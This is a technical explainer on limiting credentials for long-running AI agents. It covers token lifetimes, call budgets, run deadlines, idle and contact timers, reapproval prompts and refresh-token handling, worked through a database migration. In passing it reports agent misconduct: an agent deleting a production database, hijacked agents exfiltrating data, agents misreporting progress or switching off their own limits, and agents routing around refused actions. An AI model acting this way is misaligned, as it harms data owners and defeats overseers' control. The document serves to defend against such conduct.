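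GitGuardian recommends dividing a long workflow into stages and giving each stage its own narrow credential. It considers this more important to security than the exact lifetime. In the migration, a token that covers only the tables currently being copied would expose far less than one that covers all of them, even if both lasted an hour.

Revocation also affects the choice. One factor Lodderstedt lists is how soon a change to the grant should take effect. If the databases only read the token's signed contents, a change can take up to an hour to take effect with a one-hour token, so a company that needs to cut off access within ten minutes needs tokens that last ten minutes or less. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* similarly uses tokens that last about five minutes and must then be renewed, which the issuer can refuse to do. A company whose databases check each request with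 the issuer can use longer-lived tokens, provided that somebody is watching for trouble.

Administrators can't always choose an access token's lifetime. For example, according to Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes*, they can't set it for managed identities, which Microsoft's cloud provides to programs that run there. In that case, they can adjust only what the token gives access to and the rate limit.

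### Counting calls instead of minutes

A time limit on a token restricts a thief only indirectly, because the harm comes from the calls he makes with it. An issuer could instead allow a fixed number of calls with each token. Lodderstedt described this in 2013 as a defence against replay, in which an attacker reuses a captured token. Once the client reaches that number, it has to use its refresh token or ask the user to authorise it again.

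Agents have revived interest in limiting a token by number of operations because they can work so fast. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, calls expiry by time "ill-suited for high-velocity agents". One example is an agent that reallocates an advertising budget with hundreds of calls in a few seconds. South argues that when an agent passes a narrowed token to a sub-agent without contacting the issuer, nobody can reliably revoke that token quickly. A set number of operations limits the harm from a late revocation to a predictable amount.

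*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) turns this into a mathematical model. Parakhin, an engineer at Okta, compares tokens to the local copies of shared data that processor cores keep, which become out of date when another core changes the data. A token is a local copy of a permission, and it becomes out of date when the issuer revokes that permission. Under a time limit, an agent that makes *v* calls per unit of time can make up to *v* × TTL unauthorised calls before its token expires. This is the exposure formula without the term for effective revocation.

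In Parakhin's proof for call limits, each credential has a budget of *n* calls. If the agent has used *k* of them when the issuer revokes the permission, it can still make the remaining *n* − *k* calls. It then has to ask the issuer for a new credential, and the issuer refuses. The agent can therefore make at most *n* unauthorised calls after revocation for each capability, which is Parakhin's term for a single permission. This limit does not depend on the agent's speed, because a faster agent only reaches the refusal sooner.

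Parakhin tested the model in a simulation that measures time in abstract units called ticks. In the main scenario, one agent updates sales records at 100 calls per tick, and the issuer revokes the agent's credential at the start.

| Method | Calculation | Unauthorised calls |
|---|---|---|
| Time-based lease of 60 ticks | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Periodic check with the issuer, every 23 ticks | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
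| Immediate invalidation, with a network delay of 5 ticks | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| Budget of 50 calls | 50 | 50 |

The lease allowed 120 times as many unauthorised calls as the budget. Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten calls a second should not hold credentials limited by time.

### Testing the case for call limits

The simulation does not fully support that conclusion. Nothing in the main scenario is random, so all ten runs of each method gave exactly the result of the multiplication in the table. Parakhin acknowledges this and treats the match as confirmation of the formulas. The match confirms that the program implements the formulas, but it is not evidence about a real service.

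The comparison is also uneven. At 100 calls per tick, a 50-call budget lasts half a tick, so an agent whose access was still valid would have to renew twice per tick, compared with once every 60 ticks under the lease. A half-tick lease would also have allowed 50 calls and required as many renewals as the budget. Most of the 120-fold difference therefore comes from renewing 120 times as often.

Parakhin's own banking scenario supports this. It compares a 60-call budget with a 120-tick lease for ten agents in a chain of delegation. Each agent acts in about half of the ticks, so 60 calls take about 120 ticks and the two limits are roughly equal. The budget allowed 32.3 unauthorised calls on average and the lease 29.9. The budget's results also varied much more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 13.0 against 2.6. In a third scenario, Parakhin reports a 184-fold advantage for the budget,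 but the lease there lasts 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so no lease could expire.

A call limit behaves differently from a time limit only when the call rate changes. In the migration, the agent makes two calls a second, so a token limited to 600 calls runs out every five minutes. The agent uses 432 tokens and renews 431 times, exactly as with five-minute tokens, and the same share of runs breaks. But a thief who makes 100 calls a second gets up to 30,000 calls from a five-minute token and no more than 600 from the call-limited one. If the agent waits overnight for an answer, a five-minute token expires, but a call-limited token with unused calls could still work weeks later. A call limit therefore needs an expiry time alongside it.

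The limit holds only if the service, or a gateway in front of it, does the counting. In the pseudocode for Parakhin's simulation, the agent keeps the remaining count and asks for a new credential when the count reaches zero. A thief with a copied token will ignore that count, and a hijacked agent may too.

Even with an accurate count, a budget limits the number of unauthorised operations but not their effect. Parakhin acknowledges this limitation, noting that an attacker could use all *n* operations on the most harmful actions. He cites an incident at Replit, where an AI coding agent deleted a production database, as an example of the danger of time-limited credentials. The incident is a poor argument for budgets, because deleting a database can take a single call, which a 50-call budget would allow.

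*Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a way around this. The model never holds credentials for the database or the payment service and can only propose actions. A separate component issues a token for one specific action, with an expiry time and a ceiling on the action's possible cost. The token doesn't work if circumstances have changed since the component priced the action, or if the cost would now exceed the ceiling. The drawback is that somebody has to price every kind of action in advance, which is easier for a refund than for a change to a customer table.

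Delegation can also multiply the number of calls allowed. If the main agent and its four sub-agents each have a 600-call budget, together they can make 3,000 calls. Parakhin's proof does not rule this out, since it covers each capability separately. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of an agent with permission to buy one item. It passes the job to two others, each of which may buy one, and the company ends up with two items although no agent has exceeded its limit.

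Zhou and Zhang's remedy is a shared record. Before each purchase, the system checks how much of the limit remains and reserves part of it in one indivisible step, so that two agents can't both reserve the last item. Retries make the counting harder. If a request times out, the system can't determine whether to count it, so the request needs an identifier that stays the same across attempts. An ordinary program repeats the same request, but an agent may change its plan and send a different one, which the system can't recognise as a retry.

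### Clocks and shared counters

The best reply to South is that a time limit needs no such record, because each database can compare the token's expiry time with its own clock, without contacting the issuer or the other database. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft for US agencies and their cloud suppliers, notes that people typically see tokens of this kind as more effective for services that handle large volumes of calls. Databases can't enforce a call limit this independently. If the migration's token works at two databases and each keeps its own count, a 600-call budget allows up to 1,200 calls. If the databases share a count, they must update it at every request, and the migration stops when the counter is unavailable.

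A narrower token avoids most of this. *SAGA* (2025) describes a working system in which one agent obtains a token to contact one other agent. The receiving agent issues the token, which carries an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, and checks both limits itself. Nobody else accepts the token, so the receiving agent doesn't have to share its request count. When a token runs out, the first agent makes another round trip to a central provider, so the total overhead is the time for one round trip and some cryptography per token.

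That overhead was small in *SAGA*'s tests. The two agents and the provider were spread across Asia, Europe and the western United States, and each token was limited to ten requests. The protocol added 0.165 seconds to each task, less than 0.6% of the quickest task's running time. *SAGA* describes the same trade-off for this limit as for lifetimes. With a higher limit, agents contact the provider less often, but a compromised agent can do more.

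The migration could use the same approach by giving the main agent a separate one-hour token for each database. If the agent divides its 7,200 calls an hour evenly, each database receives 3,600. A cap of 4,000 calls per token leaves room for retries and causes no extra renewals in normal use. A thief who copied both tokens and made 100 calls a second would use them up within 80 seconds, after at most 8,000 calls, instead of the 360,000 possible in an hour without caps. The agent's tokens would then stop working well before the hour was up, which should prompt somebody to investigate. The sub-agents would need separate caps, sized to the tables they copy.

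## Setting the overall deadline and the idle limit of a run

The migration's settings so far would let the agent keep renewing its access for months. The engineer therefore needs a deadline for the whole run and a rule for pausing it if it stalls or nobody wants it any more.

### A deadline that renewal can't extend

1. Estimate how long the run will take, ideally from a trial. If copying a twentieth of the rows takes 1 hour 48 minutes, the whole job should take 36 hours.
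2. Add a margin for slow periods and retries, then move the end to a time when somebody is at work.
3. Count from the moment a person approved the run, and record the result with the grant as a date and time, so that a restart can't shift it.
4. Have the issuer refuse every renewal after that time and shorten any token that would outlast it.
5. Give every derived credential the same end or an earlier one.

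For the migration, a 12-hour margin gives a 48-hour deadline, which falls at 08:00 on Wednesday. A four-hour margin would end the run at midnight on Tuesday, and if the job ran five hours late, it would lose its access with nobody there to extend it. The 12-hour margin adds up to eight hours of exposure, but only if the engineer doesn't revoke the grant when the job finishes.

Step 4 has two parts because a one-hour token issued at 07:59 on Wednesday, one minute before the run's deadline, would otherwise last until 08:59. The issuer should set each token to expire at the end of its normal lifetime or at the run's deadline, whichever comes first. The 07:59 token would then expire at 08:00.

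Step 5 matters because delegation can extend access past the run's deadline. Suppose the main agent starts a sub-agent 40 hours into the run and the sub-agent gets its own 48-hour deadline. The sub-agent could then work until midnight at the end of Thursday, 40 hours after the main agent lost its access. Some credentials, such as permanent API keys, can't be set to expire. The engineer has to withhold these from the agent or give them to a credential broker that stops using them on the agent's behalf at 08:00 on Wednesday.

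A person can still extend the run, but only by making a new decision with a new end date.

### How long agents run

Published figures are a poor substitute for a trial, because runs vary from seconds to days. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median is about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. These figures come from interactive sessions, so they are of little use for jobs that people leave running overnight.

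First-hand accounts describe much longer runs. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. The best-documented long project is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes about 50 automated workflows that ran over 11 days in May, with up to 64 agents at a time. They produced 6,502 commits, or saved sets of changes. Anthropic owns Bun and supplied the model, so Sumner has an interest in the result, but he published an hour-by-hour count of the commits.

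Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the output and correcting the workflows, so the port was not a single unattended run. The translation took about two days and fixing the compiler errors about 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* An organisation planning something similar could give each phase its own deadline and ask for a new approval between phases, when there is a result to look at.

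*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model is expected to complete half the time. The measure is easy to mistake for a run length, but one of the researchers behind it wrote in January that it "is not the length of time AIs can work independently" (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a deadline based on that figure would often be too long. For the migration it would be far too short, because the copying time depends on the amount of data.

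### One long deadline or several short ones

Instead of approving 48 hours at once, the engineer could approve 12 hours at a time. The approvals would expire at 20:00 on Monday, 08:00 on Tuesday and 20:00 on Tuesday. She would have to reapprove the job twice if it finishes exactly on time, and three times if it runs a minute late.

Two of those three times fall in the evening. If she doesn't see the evening requests until the next morning, the agent works only from 08:00 to 20:00 each day and finishes at 20:00 on Wednesday, a day late. Approving 24 hours at a time avoids this delay, because the only request comes at 08:00 on Tuesday.

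| | 48 hours at once | 24 hours at a time | 12 hours at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reapprovals in a 36-hour run | None | 1 | 2, or 3 if the job runs late |
| Longest a hijacked agent keeps access before a person decides | 48 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Average for a hijacking at a random moment in the run | 30 hours | 14 hours | 6 hours |
| Delay if nobody answers in the evening | None | None | 24 hours |

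The exposure figures are based on the assumptions that the attacker keeps the agent running after the job is done and that the engineer recognises the hijacking when she next has to decide.

The 12-hour schedule is best on average, but the timing of the approvals also matters. If the hijacking happens at 23:00 on Monday, the attacker has nine hours under both the 12-hour and 24-hour schedules, until the next decision at 08:00 on Tuesday. With a single 48-hour approval, the attacker has 33 hours. For this job, approving 24 hours at a time looks like the best choice, because it gives the same overnight protection as the 12-hour schedule and needs only one request, during working hours. The second 24-hour period ends at 08:00 on Wednesday, so the 48-hour deadline still applies.

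### What counts as activity

How well an idle limit works depends on the definition of activity. Each of the four plausible definitions can cause the limit to stop a run that is still working or let a stalled one continue.

| What resets the idle clock | When it keeps a run alive wrongly | When it stops a run wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | The agent has stopped, but its software still sends automatic keep-alive messages | The agent spends a long time on files it has already downloaded |
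| Tool calls | The agent repeats the same failed call | The agent starts a six-hour backup and waits |
| Progress on the task | A hijacked agent does its job while also copying data for an attacker | The backup completes no tables until it ends |
| Contact with a responsible person | The person replies without looking | The agent works normally through the night |

Network traffic is the weakest of the four signals, because keep-alive messages create traffic on quiet connections to stop them from closing. Tool calls are better evidence that the agent is doing something, but an agent stuck in a loop also makes many of them.

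Measuring progress catches the loop, provided the number comes from somewhere the agent can't write to. In the migration, the new database's own row count would work, but an agent's log would not, because a confused agent can report progress it hasn't made.

Even a good measure of progress can show none for hours. Sumner's record shows no commits between 08:00 and 11:00 on 7 May, in the middle of a successful project. A two-hour idle limit based on commits would have stopped the work that morning.

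Suppose the engineer adds a six-hour backup before the copying starts. The job now takes 42 hours, which leaves six hours of margin. With a one-hour idle limit measured by tool calls or completed tables, the run would stop at 09:00 on Monday. She could raise the limit to seven hours, but then an agent that stalled at any later point could keep its access for seven hours. A better option is to make an exception for the backup alone and count the growth of the backup file as progress. She should write that exception before the run starts, because if the agent could declare its own exceptions, a hijacked agent could switch off the limit.

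### Separate timers for work and human contact

The run needs separate timers for progress and contact because neither can substitute for the other. Progress shows that the work is moving forward, and contact shows that somebody still wants it done.

For the migration, the work timer could be one hour, restarting whenever the new database's row count rises. If it runs out, the system suspends the run and alerts the engineer. The contact timer could be 24 hours, restarting only when she reapproves the run. If she doesn't reapprove it in that time, the system also suspends the run. Resetting either timer doesn't change the 48-hour deadline.

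While a run is suspended, the agent should have no credentials. The agent saves its place, and the issuer or a credential broker withholds access until the run resumes. A simple program with no access to the databases can wait for the reply or event that will wake the agent. The invoice agent from the first example waited from 02:00 to 09:00 for a colleague to answer an email. If the system had suspended it for those seven hours, a thief could not have stolen a working token from it, and an attacker could not have used it to reach the accounts.

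The wait should still count towards the deadline, because the approval gets older whether or not the agent is working. If a long wait uses up the margin, somebody has to approve an extension.

Waits of this kind are common enough to plan for. In the same study of Claude Code, Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons the agent stopped on its own. In 35% of cases it stopped to give the user a choice between approaches, in 12% because it lacked credentials or access, and in 11% to get approval. The sessions were interactive, so the percentages for unattended runs may be quite different. For a wait of a few minutes, suspending and resuming the run is probably not worth the trouble.

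### Run limits on hosted platforms

Many companies run their agents on a cloud provider's platform, which has its own time limits. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's agent platform, launched with an eight-hour session limit. In August 2026, AWS added a second option that allows sessions of up to 14 days, according to InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). The settings below come from AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* and *Instances*.

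| | MicroVMs (small virtual machines) | Instances (larger machines in the customer's account) |
|---|---|---|
| Idle limit | 15 minutes by default, up to 8 hours | 15 minutes by default, up to 14 days |
| Maximum lifetime | 8 hours by default, which is also the ceiling | 8 hours by default, up to 14 days |
| At the maximum | AWS ends the machine | AWS ends the machine but keeps its storage volumes |
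| A later request with the same session ID | Starts a new machine | Starts a new machine with the old volumes |

The 36-hour migration would need five microVMs in succession. On Instances, the engineer could set the maximum lifetime to 172,800 seconds (48 hours), but this would not be a true deadline for the run because the limit applies to each machine. Nobody can reset a machine's clock, but the next request with the same session ID starts a new machine with a new clock.

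AWS also gives agents on Instances credentials for their assigned role. Any code on the machine can read these credentials, and AWS refreshes them periodically, so a 14-day session limit doesn't cap the effective lifetime of the agent's access. AWS presents these settings mainly as a way to save computing resources, and they are suited to that. Whatever system issues the credentials has to enforce the run's deadline.

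AgentCore's idle limit depends on the status that the agent's own software reports. The platform regularly checks a status endpoint, which returns "HealthyBusy" if the software is working in the background and "Healthy" if it is waiting. AWS's *Handle asynchronous and long running agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* warns that if a long operation blocks the part of the program that responds to these checks, the platform can end a working agent's session after 15 minutes. AWS's *Troubleshoot AgentCore Runtime* describes the opposite problem, in which the software puts the current time on every response instead of the time its status last changed. The idle clock then keeps restarting, and the session lasts until its maximum lifetime.

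The two pages also contradict each other about that timestamp. One says that leaving it out makes the idle limit fire even when the agent is busy, while the other recommends leaving it out to get correct timing. Anyone planning a long run on AgentCore should test this first with a short idle limit.

On Microsoft's Foundry platform, processor use appears to keep a hosted agent alive. GAPVelocity AI's *What Breaks When an AI Agent Runs for Twelve Hours* describes a vendor's workaround, a separate heartbeat thread (a part of the program that sends regular signals) that runs for as long as the task does. When the task finishes or somebody cancels it, the thread stops, processor use falls to zero and the platform removes the idle agent. However, this thread can keep running after the main task has hung. Here too, the signal shows only that the software is running, so the engineer still needs a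 separate measure of progress.

### Asking somebody who isn't there

A contact timer is useful only if the request reaches someone who can make the decision. NIST's example of a five-minute warning suits someone at a desk. For an unattended run, the request should go to a named person and a deputy an hour or more ahead, while the agent is still working. If neither answers, the system should suspend the run rather than treat silence as consent.

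The issuer should also check that the person still has the authority to approve. Computer Weekly's *Why AI agents are triggering a rethink of enterprise identity* raises the case of an agent that works for hours while somebody locks the account behind it or its permissions should be reduced. Reapproval is a natural time to check for both.

The engineer should make her decision on the issuer's own page. The agent should not write the summary she reads there, because an agent under an attacker's influence might describe its work as routine. The issuer and the databases can supply the facts instead.

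Many existing prompts don't give users enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looked at 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. Approving a harmless-looking request to run a setup script allows whatever code the script contains.

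An agent's actions can cause harm in combination, and showing each action more clearly doesn't solve that problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines approval screens that organise the evidence around the cumulative consequences of an agent's actions. An engineer reapproving a long run needs that kind of screen, because they are judging a day's work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends that prompts show whether an action is recoverable.

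At 08:00 on Tuesday, the engineer would need to see roughly this:

- **Progress:** the agent has copied two-thirds of the rows in 24 hours, as planned.
- **Activity:** it has made 172,800 calls, and the number of rows read from the old database matches the number written to the new one.
- **Access:** the run holds five access tokens and one refresh token, and nobody has widened its permissions.
- **If she approves:** the agent can continue until 08:00 on Wednesday at the latest.
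- **If she refuses:** all five agents lose access, the new database stays incomplete and the old one is unaffected.

The comparison of rows read with rows written is the most useful item for detecting a hijacking. If the agent has read far more rows than it has written, it may be sending the rest somewhere else.

Refusing to reapprove a run is also more effective than refusing a single action, because an agent refused one action may find another way to do the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* asks what "deny" means in that case. When the whole run loses its credentials, the agent can't reach the databases by another route.

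### Whether anyone reads the request

The main objection to reapproval is the one Fisher and Galluzzo raised about frequent prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, and the evidence for it is fairly strong. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of those prompts are probably harmless.

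Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the engineer would. Anthropic was also making the case for its automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

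In a separate experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also found approval rates that were high for a safeguard. People who relied on prompts approved 40% of the overreaching actions they were shown, while people who had written permission rules in advance approved 67% of the overreaching actions that their rules referred back to them. The analysis was exploratory, and the rules had already dealt with some actions, so the comparison doesn't show that writing rules makes people less careful.

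These studies tested prompts for single actions, which come much more often than a daily reapproval. People seem to behave differently when they judge something larger. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect a preference for another approach more than caution, but a user who rejects a plan has usually read at least part of it.

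This is a reason to ask rarely and to show a summary of the run each time. Hourly reapproval would mean 35 requests during the migration, many of them at night. The engineer is more likely to read a single request on Tuesday morning. Experienced Claude Code users seem to have moved in a similar direction. Anthropic found that they let the agent work without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

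Automatic checks can take over much of the routine reviewing between approvals. Claude Code's checker blocks risky actions and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and migrating the customer database is surely one.

Nobody has measured how often people catch a hijacked run at a daily reapproval. If the engineer did no better than Anthropic's testers, two reapprovals would catch about a quarter of the hijackings that began before the first. The 48-hour deadline has to stop the rest, so a routine reapproval should not be able to extend it. Extending the run beyond Wednesday morning should require a separate request with a reason and a new end date, and preferably a second person's approval.

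## Renewing access during a run

The migration's access must end by the deadline. Until then, the main agent has to replace its one-hour access token 35 times to finish the job. The issuer can refuse any replacement, but the basic OAuth procedure requires it to check very little before deciding. An engineer who wants more checks has to set them up herself.

### The refresh exchange

At each renewal, the agent sends its refresh token to the issuer over an encrypted connection and, if it has credentials of its own, proves which application it is. Before returning a new access token, the issuer checks that it gave this refresh token to this application and that the token is still valid. If the token is no longer valid, the issuer returns the error code `invalid_grant`, and the agent needs new approval.

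Watson (2026) states in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* that a refresh token only obtains access tokens within an existing permission. It doesn't grant or renew that permission, so 35 successful token renewals don't show that anyone has reconsidered the approval.

A program on a company server can prove its identity with a secret, but a program on someone's laptop usually can't keep one secret. OAuth's term for a program that can't is "public client". Without further protection, a thief who copies a public client's refresh token can use it as easily as the client can.

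### Rotation and reuse detection

RFC 9700, the IETF's current security guidance for OAuth, published in January 2025, requires issuers to protect public clients' refresh tokens by either binding each token to a key that the client holds or rotating the tokens. With rotation, the issuer supplies a new refresh token at every renewal and cancels the old one, but keeps a record linking the two.

Suppose the migration's issuer rotates tokens, and a thief copies the refresh token at 10:05 on Monday and uses it at once. The issuer gives him a new pair of tokens and cancels the refresh token that the agent still holds. When the agent tries to renew with the cancelled token at 11:00, the issuer detects that two parties have had the same token, but it can't determine which of them is the thief. It revokes the active refresh token, which shuts out the thief, and the agent has to get a new approval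 from the engineer.

The theft went unnoticed for 55 minutes. If the thief renewed again just before 11:00, the new access token could work until almost noon at a database that checks only the token's signed contents.

Rotation detects theft only if both the thief and the agent use the same refresh token. The agent renews for the last time at 19:00 on Tuesday, so a thief who copies the token at 19:30 can renew it without being detected. Revoking the grant when the job finishes prevents further renewals. Rotation also can't detect a hijacked agent, because only one program is using the token.

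Software doesn't always enable both parts of this protection by default. Django OAuth Toolkit, which developers use to build issuers, rotates refresh tokens by default, according to its *RFC 9700 Security Best Current Practice*. But a developer has to enable a separate setting to revoke the whole family of related tokens when somebody replays an old one. Without that setting, a thief who renews before the agent does can keep access while the issuer rejects the agent's token.

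The IETF also allows issuers to revoke refresh tokens when a user changes her password or logs out. This is sensible for a person's own applications, but it could stop the migration on Monday evening because the engineer logged out before going home. She should check whether her issuer does this before she starts the run.

### When four sub-agents share a refresh token

In the inventory, only the main agent holds the refresh token, and it obtains access tokens for the four sub-agents. Suppose a developer tries to simplify this by putting the refresh token in a shared file, so that each sub-agent can renew its own access token. The sub-agents' first access tokens all expire at 09:00.

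1. At 08:55, two sub-agents read the same refresh token from the file and send it to the issuer.
2. The first request arrives. The issuer returns a new access token and a new refresh token, and cancels the old one.
3. The second request arrives a tenth of a second later with the cancelled token.
4. The issuer treats this as a possible theft and revokes the new refresh token.
5. The last access token expires at 09:55. By then none of the sub-agents can work, and they stay idle until the engineer approves the run again.

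The issuer receives the same pattern of requests that a thief and his victim would produce, even though nobody has stolen anything. If each sub-agent had its own copy of the refresh token instead of reading a shared file, the second one to renew would trigger the alarm even if the two requests didn't coincide.

Renewing at random times makes collisions less likely, but they would still stop too many runs. If four sub-agents each pick a random moment in a ten-minute window and take a fifth of a second to renew, the chance of a collision is about 0.4% each hour. Over 35 hourly renewals, collisions would stop about 13% of runs. Locking the file so that only one sub-agent can renew at a time would prevent collisions, and is a first step towards a credential broker.

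### Brokers, separate grants, token exchange and keys

A credential broker avoids the problem because only the broker renews tokens, and it handles requests one at a time. Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026) describes a commercial example, Token Vault. The user consents once, and the vault stores the refresh token. For each operation, the agent requests an access token that lasts minutes. An attacker who compromises the agent gets only the access token the agent has at that moment. Auth0 is describing its own product, but any broker that doesn't share the refresh token offers this protection.

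*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes a stricter broker, which never gives the agent a token that the outside service would accept. The agent sends the broker a key-bound delegation token and a description of the call it wants, and the broker makes the call and returns only the answer. The paper's time limits are proposed requirements, not measurements of a working system. Delegation tokens should last 15 minutes and must not last more than an hour. When a user revokes one, the broker must disable it within one second and every token descended from it within five.

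Sweeney argues that a compromised agent would then have no service credentials to leak. That is a real gain, but a hijacked agent could still request customer records through calls the broker allows it to make. All 259,200 of the migration's calls would also pass through the broker, so an outage would stop the work immediately, whereas a broker that only renews tokens can be down for a while before anyone notices.

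Proposals differ on whether agents should hold refresh tokens. A draft by Zhu, which Sweeney discusses, defines delegated refresh tokens that agents can hold and use while the user is offline. This removes the broker from the path but leaves a long-lived credential within reach of a hijacked agent. Hartman agrees with Sweeney that agents should not have refresh tokens, and has drafted a specification for a broker that gives agents short-lived substitutes for the credentials in its vault.

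Separate grants are simpler. The engineer approves each agent individually, and each has its own refresh token, so a legitimate renewal by one agent can't be mistaken for theft of another's token. She can also end one sub-agent's access without disturbing the rest. But she has to give five approvals, set five deadlines and revoke five grants, and nobody is available to approve a sub-agent that the main agent tries to start at 03:00. Separate grants work for a small, fixed team of agents.

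Token exchange, which the IETF standardised as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. As Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, explains, the request can identify both a subject, on whose behalf the work is done, and an actor, who does it. For the migration, the procedure would be:

1. The broker sends the issuer a token that represents the engineer's approval, together with one that identifies the sub-agent.
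2. It asks for access to that sub-agent's tables only.
3. The issuer checks both tokens and the requested access.
4. It returns a one-hour access token for the sub-agent, without a refresh token.

The sub-agent has nothing to rotate and must go back to the broker after an hour. Revoking the original token doesn't necessarily end the one issued in the exchange, because RFC 8693, as Sweeney notes, leaves revocation to each implementation. In February 2026, a member of the OAuth working group's mailing list reported that a compromised program in the middle of a chain can combine a subject token from one delegation with an actor token from another. The issuer may then sign a token that records a delegation that never happened. Sweeney's answer is to have the broker sign a receipt at each step that names both agents and both tokens.

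Key-bound refresh tokens also avoid the false alarm. A copied token is useless without its private key, so the issuer doesn't have to rotate the tokens, and without rotation a second request can't present a cancelled one. But sub-agents still can't share a token safely, because copying the key to all of them would recreate the original weakness. A thief could take the key along with the token.

Ganesan proposes keeping the keys in secure hardware that the model's process can't read. Each sub-agent has its own key, and its permissions must be a subset of its parent's and expire no later than the parent's do. Ganesan has not built a full implementation. For the migration, a broker combined with token exchange is probably the best choice, with key-bound tokens if the databases support them.

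### When to renew, and when to retry

An agent that waits for its token to expire has no time left if the renewal fails. If the broker instead renews each one-hour token after 40 minutes, the agent has 20 minutes to recover, just enough to outlast the 20-minute issuer outage considered earlier. This raises the number of renewals in 36 hours from 35 to 53. The old and new tokens overlap for 20 minutes at each renewal, so the inventory should allow for two working access tokens per agent. Renewing a five-minute token at the same fraction of its lifetime leaves only 100 seconds to recover.

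Spacing renewals randomly protects the issuer from bursts of requests. Suppose a company starts 1,000 runs like this one at 08:00, each with five agents. If every agent renews after exactly 40 minutes, the issuer receives 5,000 requests at 08:40. If each agent instead picks a random moment between 08:30 and 08:40, the issuer receives about eight requests a second. Each agent should pick a new random moment for every renewal.

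The broker should retry after a timeout or a server error, waiting longer after each failure. If it waits one second and then doubles the wait each time, ten retries take about 17 minutes, which fits within the 20 available. Adding a small random amount to each wait keeps thousands of agents from retrying together when the issuer comes back. The broker should not retry after an `invalid_grant` error, because the issuer has refused the token and sending it again won't help.

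Rotating refresh tokens makes retries risky. If the issuer rotates the token but the network loses its reply, the broker will retry with the old, cancelled token, and the issuer may revoke the grant. Some issuers accept the previous token for a few seconds to allow for lost replies, but a thief can also use it during that time. A key-bound token that the issuer doesn't rotate is safer to retry with, because the broker can send it as often as necessary.

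### What to check before renewing

A broker can ask more than whether the refresh token is valid. Five checks would cover the main reasons for ending the migration's access.

| Condition | Where the broker finds the answer | What happens if it isn't met |
|---|---|---|
| The task is still open | The company's job tracker | The broker refuses and asks the issuer to revoke the grant |
| The owner still has the authority to approve the run | The staff directory and the databases' permission lists | The broker refuses until another authorised person takes over |
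| The deadline has not passed | The date and time recorded with the grant | The broker refuses; shortly before the deadline, it issues a shorter token |
| No security alert is open | The monitoring system | The broker refuses and notifies a person |
| The policy is current | The system that stores the company's rules for agents | The broker applies the new rules, which may mean a narrower token |

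As with the measure of progress, none of these answers should come from the agent.

The engineer also has to decide what happens when a check can't be completed. If the staff directory is down at 02:00, refusing to renew stops a legitimate migration, but renewing anyway lets an attacker avoid the check by taking the directory down. One compromise is to issue a single 15-minute token, alert somebody, and refuse the next renewal if the directory is still down. Each check adds another system that can interrupt the run, so a low-risk job may not need all five.

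The broker runs these checks only at renewal, so an agent that would fail them can keep its access for up to an hour. The checks are much better at catching out-of-date approvals and finished tasks than at catching hijackings, because an agent hijacked at noon on Monday still has an open task, an authorised owner and plenty of time left. The broker will renew that agent's access unless the monitoring system has raised an alert.

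### Standing permission that can't act

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) presents AgentBound, a framework that builds the policy check into the credentials. It is for agents that repeatedly return to the same work unattended, and it has two levels of delegation.

The owner signs a standing delegation that names the agent, its maximum permissions, its schedule and a fixed end date. The agent can't use this delegation to act at outside services. At the start of each work cycle, AgentBound uses the standing delegation to create a task delegation, which has narrower permissions and expires soon. Before doing so, AgentBound fetches the owner's current "constitution", a signed set of rules for the agent's behavior, and records that version's cryptographic fingerprint in the task delegation.

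For example, the engineer might decide at 14:20 on Monday that the agent must not touch the payment tables until a colleague has checked them. If each cycle lasts an hour and the next begins at 15:00, the agent works under the old rules until 15:00 and follows the new one from then on. The engineer doesn't have to approve the whole run again. The migration is one continuous job, so she would first have to divide it into cycles, perhaps one for each group of tables.

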